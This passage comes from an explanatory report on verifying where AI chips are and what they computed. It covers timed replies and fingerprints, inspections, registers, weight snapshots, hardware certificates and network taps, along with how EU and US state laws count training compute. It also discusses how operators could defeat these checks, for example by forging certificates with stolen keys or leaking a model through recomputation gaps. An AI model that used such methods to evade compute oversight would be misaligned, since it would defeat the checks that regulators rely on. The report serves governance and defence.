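These results are good for a first attempt, but a large site would need much better ones. A verifier checking 50,000 chips with a 1.2% error rate would misidentify 600 in each round, and even the lower end of the second interval implies 750 mistakes. The task was also easier than a verifier's would be, because the software only had to find the closest match among 24 known chips. A verifier would have to pick out one chip among tens of thousands and reject chips that were never on record.

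Timing is also a problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of 1%, or 29 milliseconds, would make the chip's location uncertain by 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the running time has to be consistent, and that an operator must not be able to speed up or simulate the test. They also say that researchers need to check whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature. In case an operator breaks one fingerprinting method, they propose developing many, including some that the operator hasn't seen.

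Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, based on how long each processing unit takes to read from different parts of memory. They combine it with the location measurements and hash the result into a small certificate, which a verifier can check without a GPU. They tested five rented GPUs, each a different model. On one of them, an RTX 5090, the reading averaged about 350 clock cycles and typically varied by only 0.09 cycles during six hours at full load. The memory timings also differed clearly between the V100, the H200 and the B200, which would help a verifier catch a facility that lists slower chips than it has.

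Alpay and Alpay's test of identity is weaker. It distinguished two GPUs with 100% accuracy, but one was an RTX 5090 and the other an RTX PRO 6000, which have different numbers of processing units. They acknowledge this and rely on earlier research to show that fingerprints can separate two chips of the same model. The certificate also doesn't prove that the fingerprinted GPU was in the machine that replied. For the B200, the timed replies came from a network port on the host machine, while the fingerprint came from the GPU. Hashing the replies and the fingerprint together only prevents anyone from changing them later.

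### Inspections, seals and cameras

A verifier who can enter the building can check the chips more directly. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the operator first submits an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the racks. Inspectors then count the chips and compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the inventory. The sample size is calculated in much the same way as for sampled records.

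Serial numbers are only labels, however, so a matching number doesn't prove that the equipment is real. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included showing inspectors dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works and look for signs of tampering. A stronger check is to have a sampled chip sign a message while the inspector watches, because the signature identifies the chip and the inspector can confirm which building it is in.

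An inspection establishes only which chips were there that day. Seals can cover the time between inspections by showing whether anyone has opened a rack, but data centers have to open racks for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, the northern site would replace 225 of its 50,000 chips a year, or about four a week. Each replacement would break a seal and require an entry in the records. That seems manageable, although repairs to cables, cooling and power supplies would break more seals.

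Fixed cameras can also watch a site between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to monitor nuclear material. For data centers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of at least one other and adding laser scanners that detect movement, because an operator might replace a video feed with one generated by AI. Where fixed cameras aren't practical, staff could carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives them unpredictable instructions.

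The auditor could also make random return requests, which would give an owner 24 to 48 hours to send a chip with a given serial number to a place such as a US embassy. The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of how effectively each check would enforce export controls, along with the most precise location it could confirm.

| Check | Most precise location | Rated effectiveness | Maturity for export control |
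|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Address on the paperwork | Low | Relatively established |
| On-site inspection | Rack | High | Established |
| Fixed cameras | Room | Medium | Relatively established |
| Guided video tour | Rack | Medium | Relatively established |
| Random return requests | Country or region | High | Novel |
| Timed replies | Region, or possibly a building with a server on site | High | Novel |

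CSET is stricter. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote its report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only timed replies and physical inspections currently qualify. Video and mail-in checks are not secure enough. That view of mail-in checks seems right for the two-site company, because a day or two is enough time to fetch a chip from the other site.

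CSET also compared the costs of the two qualifying methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. These comparisons favor timed replies for finding chips in the wrong country. They don't apply to identifying which building a chip is in, because distant servers can't determine that. A facility-linked system would probably use timed replies for frequent checks and send inspectors to establish the original list and investigate anomalies.

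### Registers that start at the factory

Each of these checks compares what the verifier finds with a record of what should be there. Existing records are poor for this purpose. BIS holds export licenses and shipping records, but they show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many are on site now. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The closest thing to a facility-level chip list in current US export rules comes from the Data Center Validated End User program, whose members must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

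Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of chips' serial numbers and owners. If it began at the factory, it could also hold each chip's public key and fingerprints, and record every later sale, move, repair and disposal. Registering chips at the factory would be fairly easy because so few companies make advanced chips. Tracking them afterward is harder because, although some of Nvidia's chips go straight to the final customer, others pass through a server builder, one of a few large distributors and then one of many small resellers around the world. Under current US rules, Nvidia and the server builders aren't responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips.

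An auditor could follow a random sample of chips through the paperwork at each stage, but this check has the lowest rating in the table because documents can be forged. CSET would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after it changes hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without one, the record could go out of date whenever a chip is sold.

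### Older chips and undeclared sites

A new register would start with a large gap, because companies have already bought a huge number of chips. Supporters of tracking respond that these chips would need only a software update to send timed replies. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, which went on sale in 2022. However, Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports the signed reports behind Fleet Intelligence only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fingerprints could help with older chips because they need no secret key, and Alpay and Alpay's method worked on a V100, a design from 2017. An inspector could record a chip's fingerprint on a first visit, but that would give no evidence of where the chip had been before.

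None of this helps with an owner who won't cooperate. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough to fill nine sites the size of the northern one. The owners of smuggled chips have no reason to install tracking software. CSET replies that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but wouldn't stop it completely.

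Undeclared data centers are a more serious problem, because inspectors don't visit sites that aren't on the list. The IAEA at first concentrated on inspecting declared nuclear facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald say this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to assess each country as a whole, using a broad range of information about its nuclear capabilities. Avellar and Grunewald recommend the same approach for chips, with inspections as one part of a wider system.

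A complete register would help with that by showing how many chips are missing. If a country has received a million chips, and the verifier can find 950,000 in declared data centers, warehouses and scrap records, then 50,000 are unaccounted for, enough for the whole southern site. Record-keeping errors of 5% would produce the same gap with no hidden site, so the register would have to be more accurate than that. To locate any hidden site, investigators would still need the kinds of evidence BIS uses against smuggling today, such as trade data, intelligence and tips from industry, along with signs of a large building that draws a lot of power.

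## Tying a computation to the chips that performed it

Suppose the company with two data centers has proved that it carried out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and an inspector has confirmed that the northern site holds 50,000 chips. These facts don't establish that the run used those chips, so a further record has to show that it did, and during what period. If the company gives that record to the inspector at the southern site instead, some check must reject it.

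Researchers have proposed three main ways to tie a computation to the chips that performed it. Each chip can log hashes of the weights in its memory, a secure processor can sign a statement about each piece of work, or devices on the cables can hash the data going in and out. None of these is ready for a large data center, and most available figures are estimates.

### Weight snapshots

The weights of a large model don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into pieces called shards and put one on each chip. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, which change at every training step and depend on all the data and settings used so far. Shavit's design uses the shard as a fingerprint of the run. It works like this:

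1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the shard to the prover's own storage.
2. The firmware hashes the shard. It either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it with the chip's key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The prover reports the hashes to the verifier, along with a hashed training transcript that accounts for each one.
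4. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips. It checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering, and compares the hashes on each chip with the ones the prover reported.
5. The prover loads the actual shard and transcript into a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster checks them against the hashes, repeats a stretch of the training, and tests whether the result is close to the logged shard.

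The snapshots have to happen at random times so that the prover can't prepare for them. Step 5 is much like proof-of-learning, except that the transcript must also lead to a shard that was in a particular chip.

If the company gives the northern transcript to the southern inspector, the check fails, because the southern chips logged hashes of their own work. The date of each hash is less certain. A server can note when a hash arrives, but a hash that stays on the chip until an inspection needs a date from a clock that the company can't reset. A snapshot also shows which weights a chip held, but not how many operations it performed on them.

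### How many chips to inspect

The verifier doesn't need to inspect every chip, only enough to find at least one that took part in a hidden run. Shavit calculates the number of chips *s* to inspect in each round as

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ / T,

where

- *p* is the desired probability of catching the run
- *H* is the size of the run in FLOP
- *a* is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day
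- *C* is the number of chips the prover owns
- *T* is the length of the run in days
- *Tₘ* is the number of days between rounds of inspection
- *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.

The run needs H / aT chips, so H / aTC is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−fTₘ) is the chance that the chip logged at least one snapshot between inspections.

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, by an owner of 100,000 H100s. At peak speed, an H100 does 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the run takes about 115,000 chip-days. If it lasts 30 days, it needs about 3,820 chips, or 3.82% of the total. With an average of one snapshot every ten days, 95% of those chips will have logged at least one. Each inspection therefore has a 0.0382 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0363 chance of exposing the run, and a 90% chance of catching it takes

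s = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.0363) ≈ 62 chips a month.

The table in Shavit's paper gives 771 chips a year, or about 63 a month, which is the formula's result if the prover spreads the same run over a full year and uses only 314 chips. The two figures are close because a longer run uses fewer chips but faces more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that stretching out a run lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, and proves that spreading it over more chips than necessary never lowers that chance.

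The chance of catching a hidden run depends most on the run's share of the prover's chips. If the company used all 50,000 southern chips, half of its total, for a hidden 60-day run, inspecting four randomly chosen chips at the end would catch the run about 94% of the time.

The formula assumes that chips run at peak speed. At 40% utilization, the run in Shavit's example would take two and a half times as many chip-days, and about 24 inspections a month would be enough. But a snapshot isn't incriminating until the run has passed the legal limit, because the prover could have stopped before then. The 90% guarantee therefore applies only to runs that reach at least 2*H*. To catch a run by the time it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier would have to set *H* to half that amount, which would raise the number of inspections to about 125 a month.

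Snapshots also slow training. Shavit doesn't measure by how much, but warns that freezing one chip may force all the others in the run to wait. The northern site's 50,000 chips would take 5,000 snapshots a day, or one every 17 seconds. If each one held up the whole run for a second, training would take about 6% longer. With a tenth as many snapshots, the delay would fall to about 0.6%, but the verifier in Shavit's example would have to inspect about 231 chips a month instead of 62.

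These numbers seem manageable. In 2023, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch training runs of roughly this size anywhere in the world, assuming there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Two problems with the design are more serious than the number of inspectors. First, the firmware has to locate the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Second, it has no simple way to tell AI training from other work, such as climate modeling. Until someone solves this second problem, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Exempt chips could run any computation without a record, which a facility-linked proof is supposed to rule out.

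The transcript check also has to resist even a forger who uses more compute than the original run took, and no existing method is known to do this. Shavit suggests having the firmware log a hash of the data and settings when the run starts, so that the prover has to commit to a transcript before knowing what the snapshots will contain. Like the data-based seed of Choi and colleagues, this doesn't work for reinforcement learning.

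### Signed certificates and compute receipts

The hardware could produce a signed description of the work it performed, rather than logging clues for a verifier to interpret later. Baker and colleagues outline a version that uses security features inside AI chips. It depends on secure boot, which prevents a chip from running any system software that the responsible authority hasn't approved.

When the prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference, and which parts of memory will hold the weights and data. The system software compares this declaration with the code and data it can access. It then signs a certificate stating, for example, that a model came from specific code and data. The cluster's main processor could add the identity of every participating chip to the certificate. The chips could also check that the others in the cluster are running the same approved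 software, since a chip running unapproved software could do work that no certificate records.

A prover might simply withhold a certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reveal this:

- Each chip could keep a tamper-resistant count of the certificates it has issued.
- Each certificate could include the number of chip-hours the job took, so that a missing certificate leaves a gap in the total.
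- Chips could lose some of their functions unless the verifier regularly confirms that it has received their certificates.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would move this job to a separate processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a "guarantee processor" that would sit between the AI chip and everything else and could read all data and instructions going in and out. The chip and the guarantee processor would be inside an enclosure that erases their secret keys if anyone tampers with it. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the system also needs an accurate clock and a secure way for the processors to communicate, because a large run involves many chips.

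The guarantee processor would issue the receipts described earlier, which record how much computation went into each intermediate result. Simply adding them up would count the same work more than once, because the chips in a training run constantly combine their results. Suppose two chips each do one unit of work per step and then merge their results. Each receipt adds the new work to the totals on the receipts it builds on. After the first step, the merged total is 2. Both chips start the second step from that result, so each chip's receipt shows 3, and the merged total is 6 instead of 4. After ten steps, the merged total is 2,046, although the chips have done only 20 units of work.

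Ansari notes that FlexHEG designs include tracking to prevent the same work from being counted twice. In one simple approach, each receipt would list only the new work and refer to the receipts for its inputs. The verifier could then follow the references and count each receipt once.

That gives the correct total for a model, but a facility-linked proof also needs a total for each site. The same receipts can provide it if each one identifies the chip and the date. In the two-site example, northern chips would have signed all the receipts for the 10²⁶ FLOP run, so none would count toward the southern total. If the run had used both sites, sorting the receipts by chip would show how much each site contributed. The prover wouldn't need to reveal individual receipts, because the processors could combine them into a statement such as "this model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP".

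This is the most direct of the three approaches, but it depends heavily on hardware security. Some of its components exist. According to Ansari, the H100 has secret keys built in at manufacture, runs only firmware with a valid signature, and can prove to others what software it is running. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version of workload certificates is available as open-source software. They also describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used related security features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

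FlexHEGs are further from use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favors the idea, calls them "conceptual hardware modules". Their designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips would stop a determined government. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Extracting a chip's key would be especially damaging, because whoever had it could sign false certificates in the chip's name. Shavit argues that most physical attacks leave damage that an inspector could find, so even signed records would need random inspections to back them up.

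### Network taps and closed rooms

Two rival governments may never agree on a chip that both trust. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers have been trying to build mutually trusted electronics for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya instead proposes leaving the AI chips as they are and recording the traffic on the cables around them.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device to tie a computation to the chips that performed it. It begins with an optical splitter, a piece of glass that copies the light in a fiber. Because the splitter contains no electronics, both the prover and the verifier can inspect it. The verifier's processor hashes the copied traffic in small groups of packets and sends only the hashes out of the building. A second splitter gives the prover a copy of this outgoing stream, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm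 that nothing else is leaving. Each side records when the hashes arrive. To make it harder to hide messages in the traffic, the device also releases packets on a fixed schedule and fills their spare fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together.

The prover keeps the original data and a manifest, which lists the job that each stretch of traffic belonged to. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover has to supply the data behind them. That data goes into a closed room inside the data center, which could be as small as three server racks. In Cankaya's plan, the room holds at least three separate computer systems: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one from a third party. Each system

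1. checks that the data match the hashes
2. reconstructs the job and compares it with the manifest
3. repeats the computation and compares the results
4. checks whether the job complied with the rules.

The repeated computation needs powerful AI chips, which may not be secure. In Cankaya's design, a simple, trusted processor therefore gives them only the inputs and withholds the claimed output, so that a compromised chip can't just return the expected answer. Nothing leaves the room unless all the systems agree, and if they find no problem, the released output can be as short as a list of the hashes they checked. Arms-control researchers have used the same principle in CIVET, a system that analyzes radiation from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

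Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs doing inference:

| Quantity | Estimated upper bound |
|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic | 40 gigabytes per second |
| Hashes, stored by the verifier | 200 petabytes a year |
| Original data, stored by the prover | 1,260 petabytes a year |
| Hard drives for the original data | €22.5 million, under 1% of the data center's cost |

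A petabyte is a million gigabytes. These figures assume that the cluster sends every word fragment in its own packet and that the device hashes each packet separately. Hashing 100 packets at a time would reduce the hashes to 2 petabytes. It would also protect the contents better, because a verifier could work out a single word fragment by hashing every possibility until one matched.

Nobody has measured what the taps would cost a working data center. Cankaya aims for less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The only test so far is a software simulation that handled 39 megabits per second, about 1/8,000 of the estimated traffic. But the simulation wasn't built for speed, and similar hardware is already in use. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of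 engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

Training is harder to monitor this way than inference, which produces a steady stream of answers to check. A training cluster might load its data and then exchange little with the outside for weeks, so taps at the edge of the site would reveal little about what the chips were doing. Cankaya says monitoring training requires either a perimeter as large as the whole training cluster or taps on the much faster links inside it. Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap on an internal link would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only a small sample of the traffic.

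At the northern site, for example, a run that uses both buildings also uses the fast network between them. If the verifier draws one perimeter around both, it learns that the work happened at that site but not in which building. To tell the buildings apart, it would have to tap the network between them.

Taps at the edge meet the basic requirement that a record from elsewhere should fail. The northern transcript wouldn't match the traffic that the southern taps hashed during the same 60 days. But the taps identify a group of chips rather than individual ones, so the verifier still needs an inventory to know which chips are inside. The taps also don't directly prevent hidden work. Cankaya and colleagues instead aim to stop its results from getting out, but their design doesn't fully achieve this yet. They estimate that, because recomputation is inexact, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could still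 leak 40 megabits per second in the worst case, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Progress on deterministic computing would shrink this leak by making recomputation more exact.

Cankaya also suggests checking a machine by requesting random parts of the data it supposedly holds and timing the reply. This could show which weights are in a cluster's memory, but nobody has yet demonstrated that it can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

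### Choosing between the designs

| | Weight snapshots | Certificates and receipts | Network taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier has to trust | The AI chip's firmware and key, and a shared cluster | The AI chip, or a guarantee processor and its enclosure | Its own devices, and guards and sensors at the site |
| Can existing sites use it? | Only if their chips have secure firmware | Partly; FlexHEGs need new hardware around each chip | Yes, though training may need taps on internal links |
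| What leaves the building | Hashes, and the transcript if the shared cluster is elsewhere | Signed statements | Hashes and a short audit result |
| If an honest record fails | Investigation | A gap in the total, or possibly a disabled chip | Investigation |
| Status | Described | Limited software exists; receipts only described | Simulated in software |

The best method depends on the verifier. A domestic regulator can probably trust the company that makes the chips, and it can punish a developer who tampers with them. Certificates would suit this regulator well because they identify individual chips and don't require a closed room at every site. A government checking a rival has much less reason to trust the chips, especially if they come from the rival's own suppliers. For a treaty, taps look more promising, even though they identify the chips that did the work less precisely.

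Baker and colleagues propose combining on-chip and off-chip checks as independent layers, so that a prover who defeats one still has to get past the other. For example, a company that used stolen keys to forge certificates for the southern chips would also have to make them consistent with the traffic that the taps recorded.

### Error or cheating

Any of these systems will sometimes reject an honest record, if only because hardware failures are routine at this scale. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, which Cankaya and colleagues convert to about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the northern site would have one every hour, or about 1,440 during its 60-day run. Most of these interruptions wouldn't corrupt a record, but a dishonest prover could plausibly blame them for missing records.

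Hashes make errors harder to judge because a file with one wrong bit fails to match, just as a forged one does. Shavit's design reduces this problem by using the hash only to confirm that the prover supplied the original shard. The trusted cluster then compares the shard with its own result, allowing for small numerical differences.

According to Cankaya, if the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright, since it was responsible for keeping the data. If the data match but the recomputation gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. They also investigate if the computers in the closed room give different results from each other.

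A verifier can reduce false accusations by requiring several mismatches before it acts, but this makes cheating harder to catch. Suppose one honest record in 10,000 produces a mismatch by accident, and the verifier checks 3,200 records. It would find at least one mismatch in about 27% of its audits of an honest prover. If it acts only on three or more mismatches, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.4%, but the chance of catching a prover with one bad record in 1,000 also falls, from 96% to 62%. If the verifier instead checks 10,000 records and acts on five or more mismatches, the false alarm rate is still about 0.4%, and the chance of catching the cheater rises to 97%.

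This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a single software bug could spoil thousands of honest records at once. The verifier would have to check whether the failures share a cause, such as one software version or one rack. It also needs to know the normal error rate, which the advance testing that Cankaya proposes would measure. A low error rate limits how much cheating a prover can hide. Within a rate of one in 10,000, it could conceal only about 300 of the northern site's 3 million chip-days.

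Some FlexHEG designs would automatically and permanently disable a chip if its enclosure detected tampering, so a false alarm could destroy an expensive chip. Baker and colleagues prefer to keep people involved and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. When the evidence is ambiguous, they would have the verifier first ask for an explanation. If that didn't settle the matter, the verifier could carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster, or impose a partial penalty.

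Even proof of cheating may not show who is responsible. A cloud company might blame its customer, and a government might blame the cloud company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations on their own chips or in their own territory, since they should usually notice violations before an international inspector does. If they report a violation, the blame falls on the party they reported. If the inspector finds it before they report it, their silence counts as evidence that they were involved.

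## What counts as training compute

A record that ties work to particular chips shows what they computed and when. A rule about training also needs a definition that separates training from everything else the chips did. Three definitions are possible:

- computation that directly updates the model's weights
- all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including work on its data
- all computation in facilities that the operator has declared for training, whatever it was for.

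The first definition is the easiest to check, because a training transcript already records every update. The second is closest to what regulators care about, since they use compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, but someone has to judge why each job ran. The third avoids that judgment, because an inspector needs only the list of chips and the dates. But it counts unrelated work at a declared site and misses everything at an undeclared one.

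### A reinforcement-learning run at two sites

These definitions differ most clearly in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a math problem, many times. Software or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Only the update changes the weights, but *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that generating the attempts can take most of the total time.

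According to *RolloutPipe* (2026), modern training systems often generate outputs on one group of chips and update the model's weights on another. *RollArt* (2025) describes a system that puts the two groups in separate clusters, where sending new weights between them delayed generation by only 1.4 to 9.6 seconds.

Say the company with two data centers does a reinforcement-learning run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 60 days. The northern site generates and scores outputs, which takes 90% of the compute, and the southern site updates the weights, which takes the other 10%. As before, each site can complete about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Both use their remaining capacity to serve customers. The table shows each site's training compute under each definition.

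| Definition | Northern site (generates) | Southern site (updates) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| All contributing work | 9 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Declared facilities, if only the southern site is declared | 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Declared facilities, if both are declared | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

The first definition leaves out 90% of the run, so the northern site looks like an ordinary inference facility. The second and third rows have the same total by coincidence. In the third row, 90% of the total comes from serving customers at the southern site, and the northern site's share of the run is missing.

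A 90/10 split is one of many possibilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, found that an update usually takes about as long as generating the outputs for it. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), one run on eight chips spent 10.15 hours on updates and 7.51 hours waiting for outputs and scores, with some overlap between the two. The split also depends on the training method. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) compares several methods that use the same amount of data in each update. One of them, DAPO, generates three times as many outputs as the standard method, GRPO, but counting only updates would assign both about the same amount of compute.

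The split also depends on whether it refers to FLOP or to chip time. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6PD,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. About a third of this is the forward pass, which produces the model's output, and the rest is the backward pass, which calculates the gradient. Generating a token takes roughly one forward pass, or 2*P* operations. If the model trains once on everything it generates, generation therefore accounts for only 2 / (2 + 6) = 25% of the FLOP. To reach 90%, it would have to generate 27 tokens for each one it trains on.

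Generation can take up a much larger share of chip time than of FLOP, because it usually runs at a lower utilization. If generation ran at 5% utilization and updates at 40%, generation's 25% of the FLOP would take up about 73% of the chip time. The two-site example assumes 40% throughout, so a real northern site would need more chips or more days. A law that sets a limit in FLOP should say so clearly, since a facility's records will mostly show chips and hours.

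Even the narrow definition is ambiguous in some cases. In GRPO, and in the variant that *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) proposes, each update involves two forward passes and one backward pass. One of the forward passes runs through a second model, whose weights don't change. That pass may or may not count as "directly" updating the first model's weights, depending on how the definition is interpreted.

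### How current laws define the quantity

The EU uses the first two definitions for different purposes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Only compute that directly contributes to weight updates counts toward this threshold. For the higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings extra duties, developers should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

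The guidelines' annex on counting compute doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but it requires developers to count the forward passes used to generate private synthetic data (training data made by a model), including data they throw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Outputs in reinforcement learning fit that description, so the northern site's 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would probably count.

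Among US state laws, *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller set of data.) New York's RAISE Act has the same wording, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

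Neither state's definition specifies whether "reinforcement learning" includes generating the outputs. This could decide whether the law applies to the two-site company. If the company had already spent 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, counting only the updates would bring its total to 6 × 10²⁵, but counting generation as well would bring it to 1.5 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. Including generation seems the more natural reading, because reinforcement learning requires outputs to learn from, but a developer could dispute it. The two totals differ by a factor of 2.5, whereas the European Commission expects a developer's estimate to be accurate within 30%.

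This dispute wouldn't matter in the EU, since pre-training alone took the model past the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months.

The laws also differ on modified models. The European Commission treats everything the original developer does after the main pre-training run starts as work on the same model, so it all counts toward one total. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that took 10²⁶. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model in the higher category, that is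 about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the cutoff in the previous example.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered fine-tuning of the largest models with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. SB 53 has no separate figure for fine-tuning. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's model doesn't seem to qualify. A developer that plans to pass the threshold can qualify before its run gets there.

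### Teachers, failed runs and tests

Under the declared-facility definition, work in any of the remaining hard cases counts if it happened at a declared site. The other two definitions give different answers, and the EU's cumulative count falls between them.

| Work | Weight updates only | All contributing work | EU cumulative count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | No | Yes | Yes |
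| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | Yes | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No | Yes | No |
| Exploratory runs that only teach the staff something | No | Arguably | No |
| Evaluations that only measure the model | No | No | No |
| Customer conversations later used for training | No | Yes, once used | Not addressed |

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as a special case of synthetic data generation, in which the developer wants to transfer the teacher's capability. The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs but not the compute used to train the teacher. If training the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP, generating its outputs took 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the student on them took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the student's total under the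 guidelines would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's higher threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call this the "distillation loophole" in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would count everything the developer spent upstream of the final system. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to train it. They also noted that the Commission's draft guidelines supported counting teacher models. The final version moved away from that. New York also moved away from it by dropping a separate test for distilled models from its amended law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

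Casper and colleagues have the better argument about how to count compute when estimating what a model can do, because a distilled student gains abilities developed by training its teacher. But their method doesn't work for totaling a data center's compute. If a company distills ten students from one teacher, a regulator can reasonably add the teacher's 10²⁶ FLOP to each student's total. The data center that trained the teacher should still record that compute only once, because its chips did the work only once.

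The EU exempts public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public data. Casper and colleagues would also exempt free, open resources, but they suggest still counting anything the developer itself released shortly before the project, for example within six months. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model and leave the compute used to train it out of the count.

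Failed and exploratory runs are harder to classify. The European Commission excludes compute used for work that improves a model only through what the developer's staff learn, such as research into more efficient training. Casper and colleagues object to leaving out discarded branches of a project, because developers could then omit large parts of their development. They acknowledge that basic research will remain a gray area, since it contributes to many models at once.

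They would, however, exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, if the developer can justify this to an auditor. The exemption would cover dangerous-capability tests, which the EU also excludes when they are purely diagnostic. It would also cover fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, which counts under the EU guidelines because it changes the weights. The exemption avoids penalizing safety work, but a verifier would have difficulty applying it, because the chips do the same kind of computation whether fine-tuning makes a model safer or more capable.

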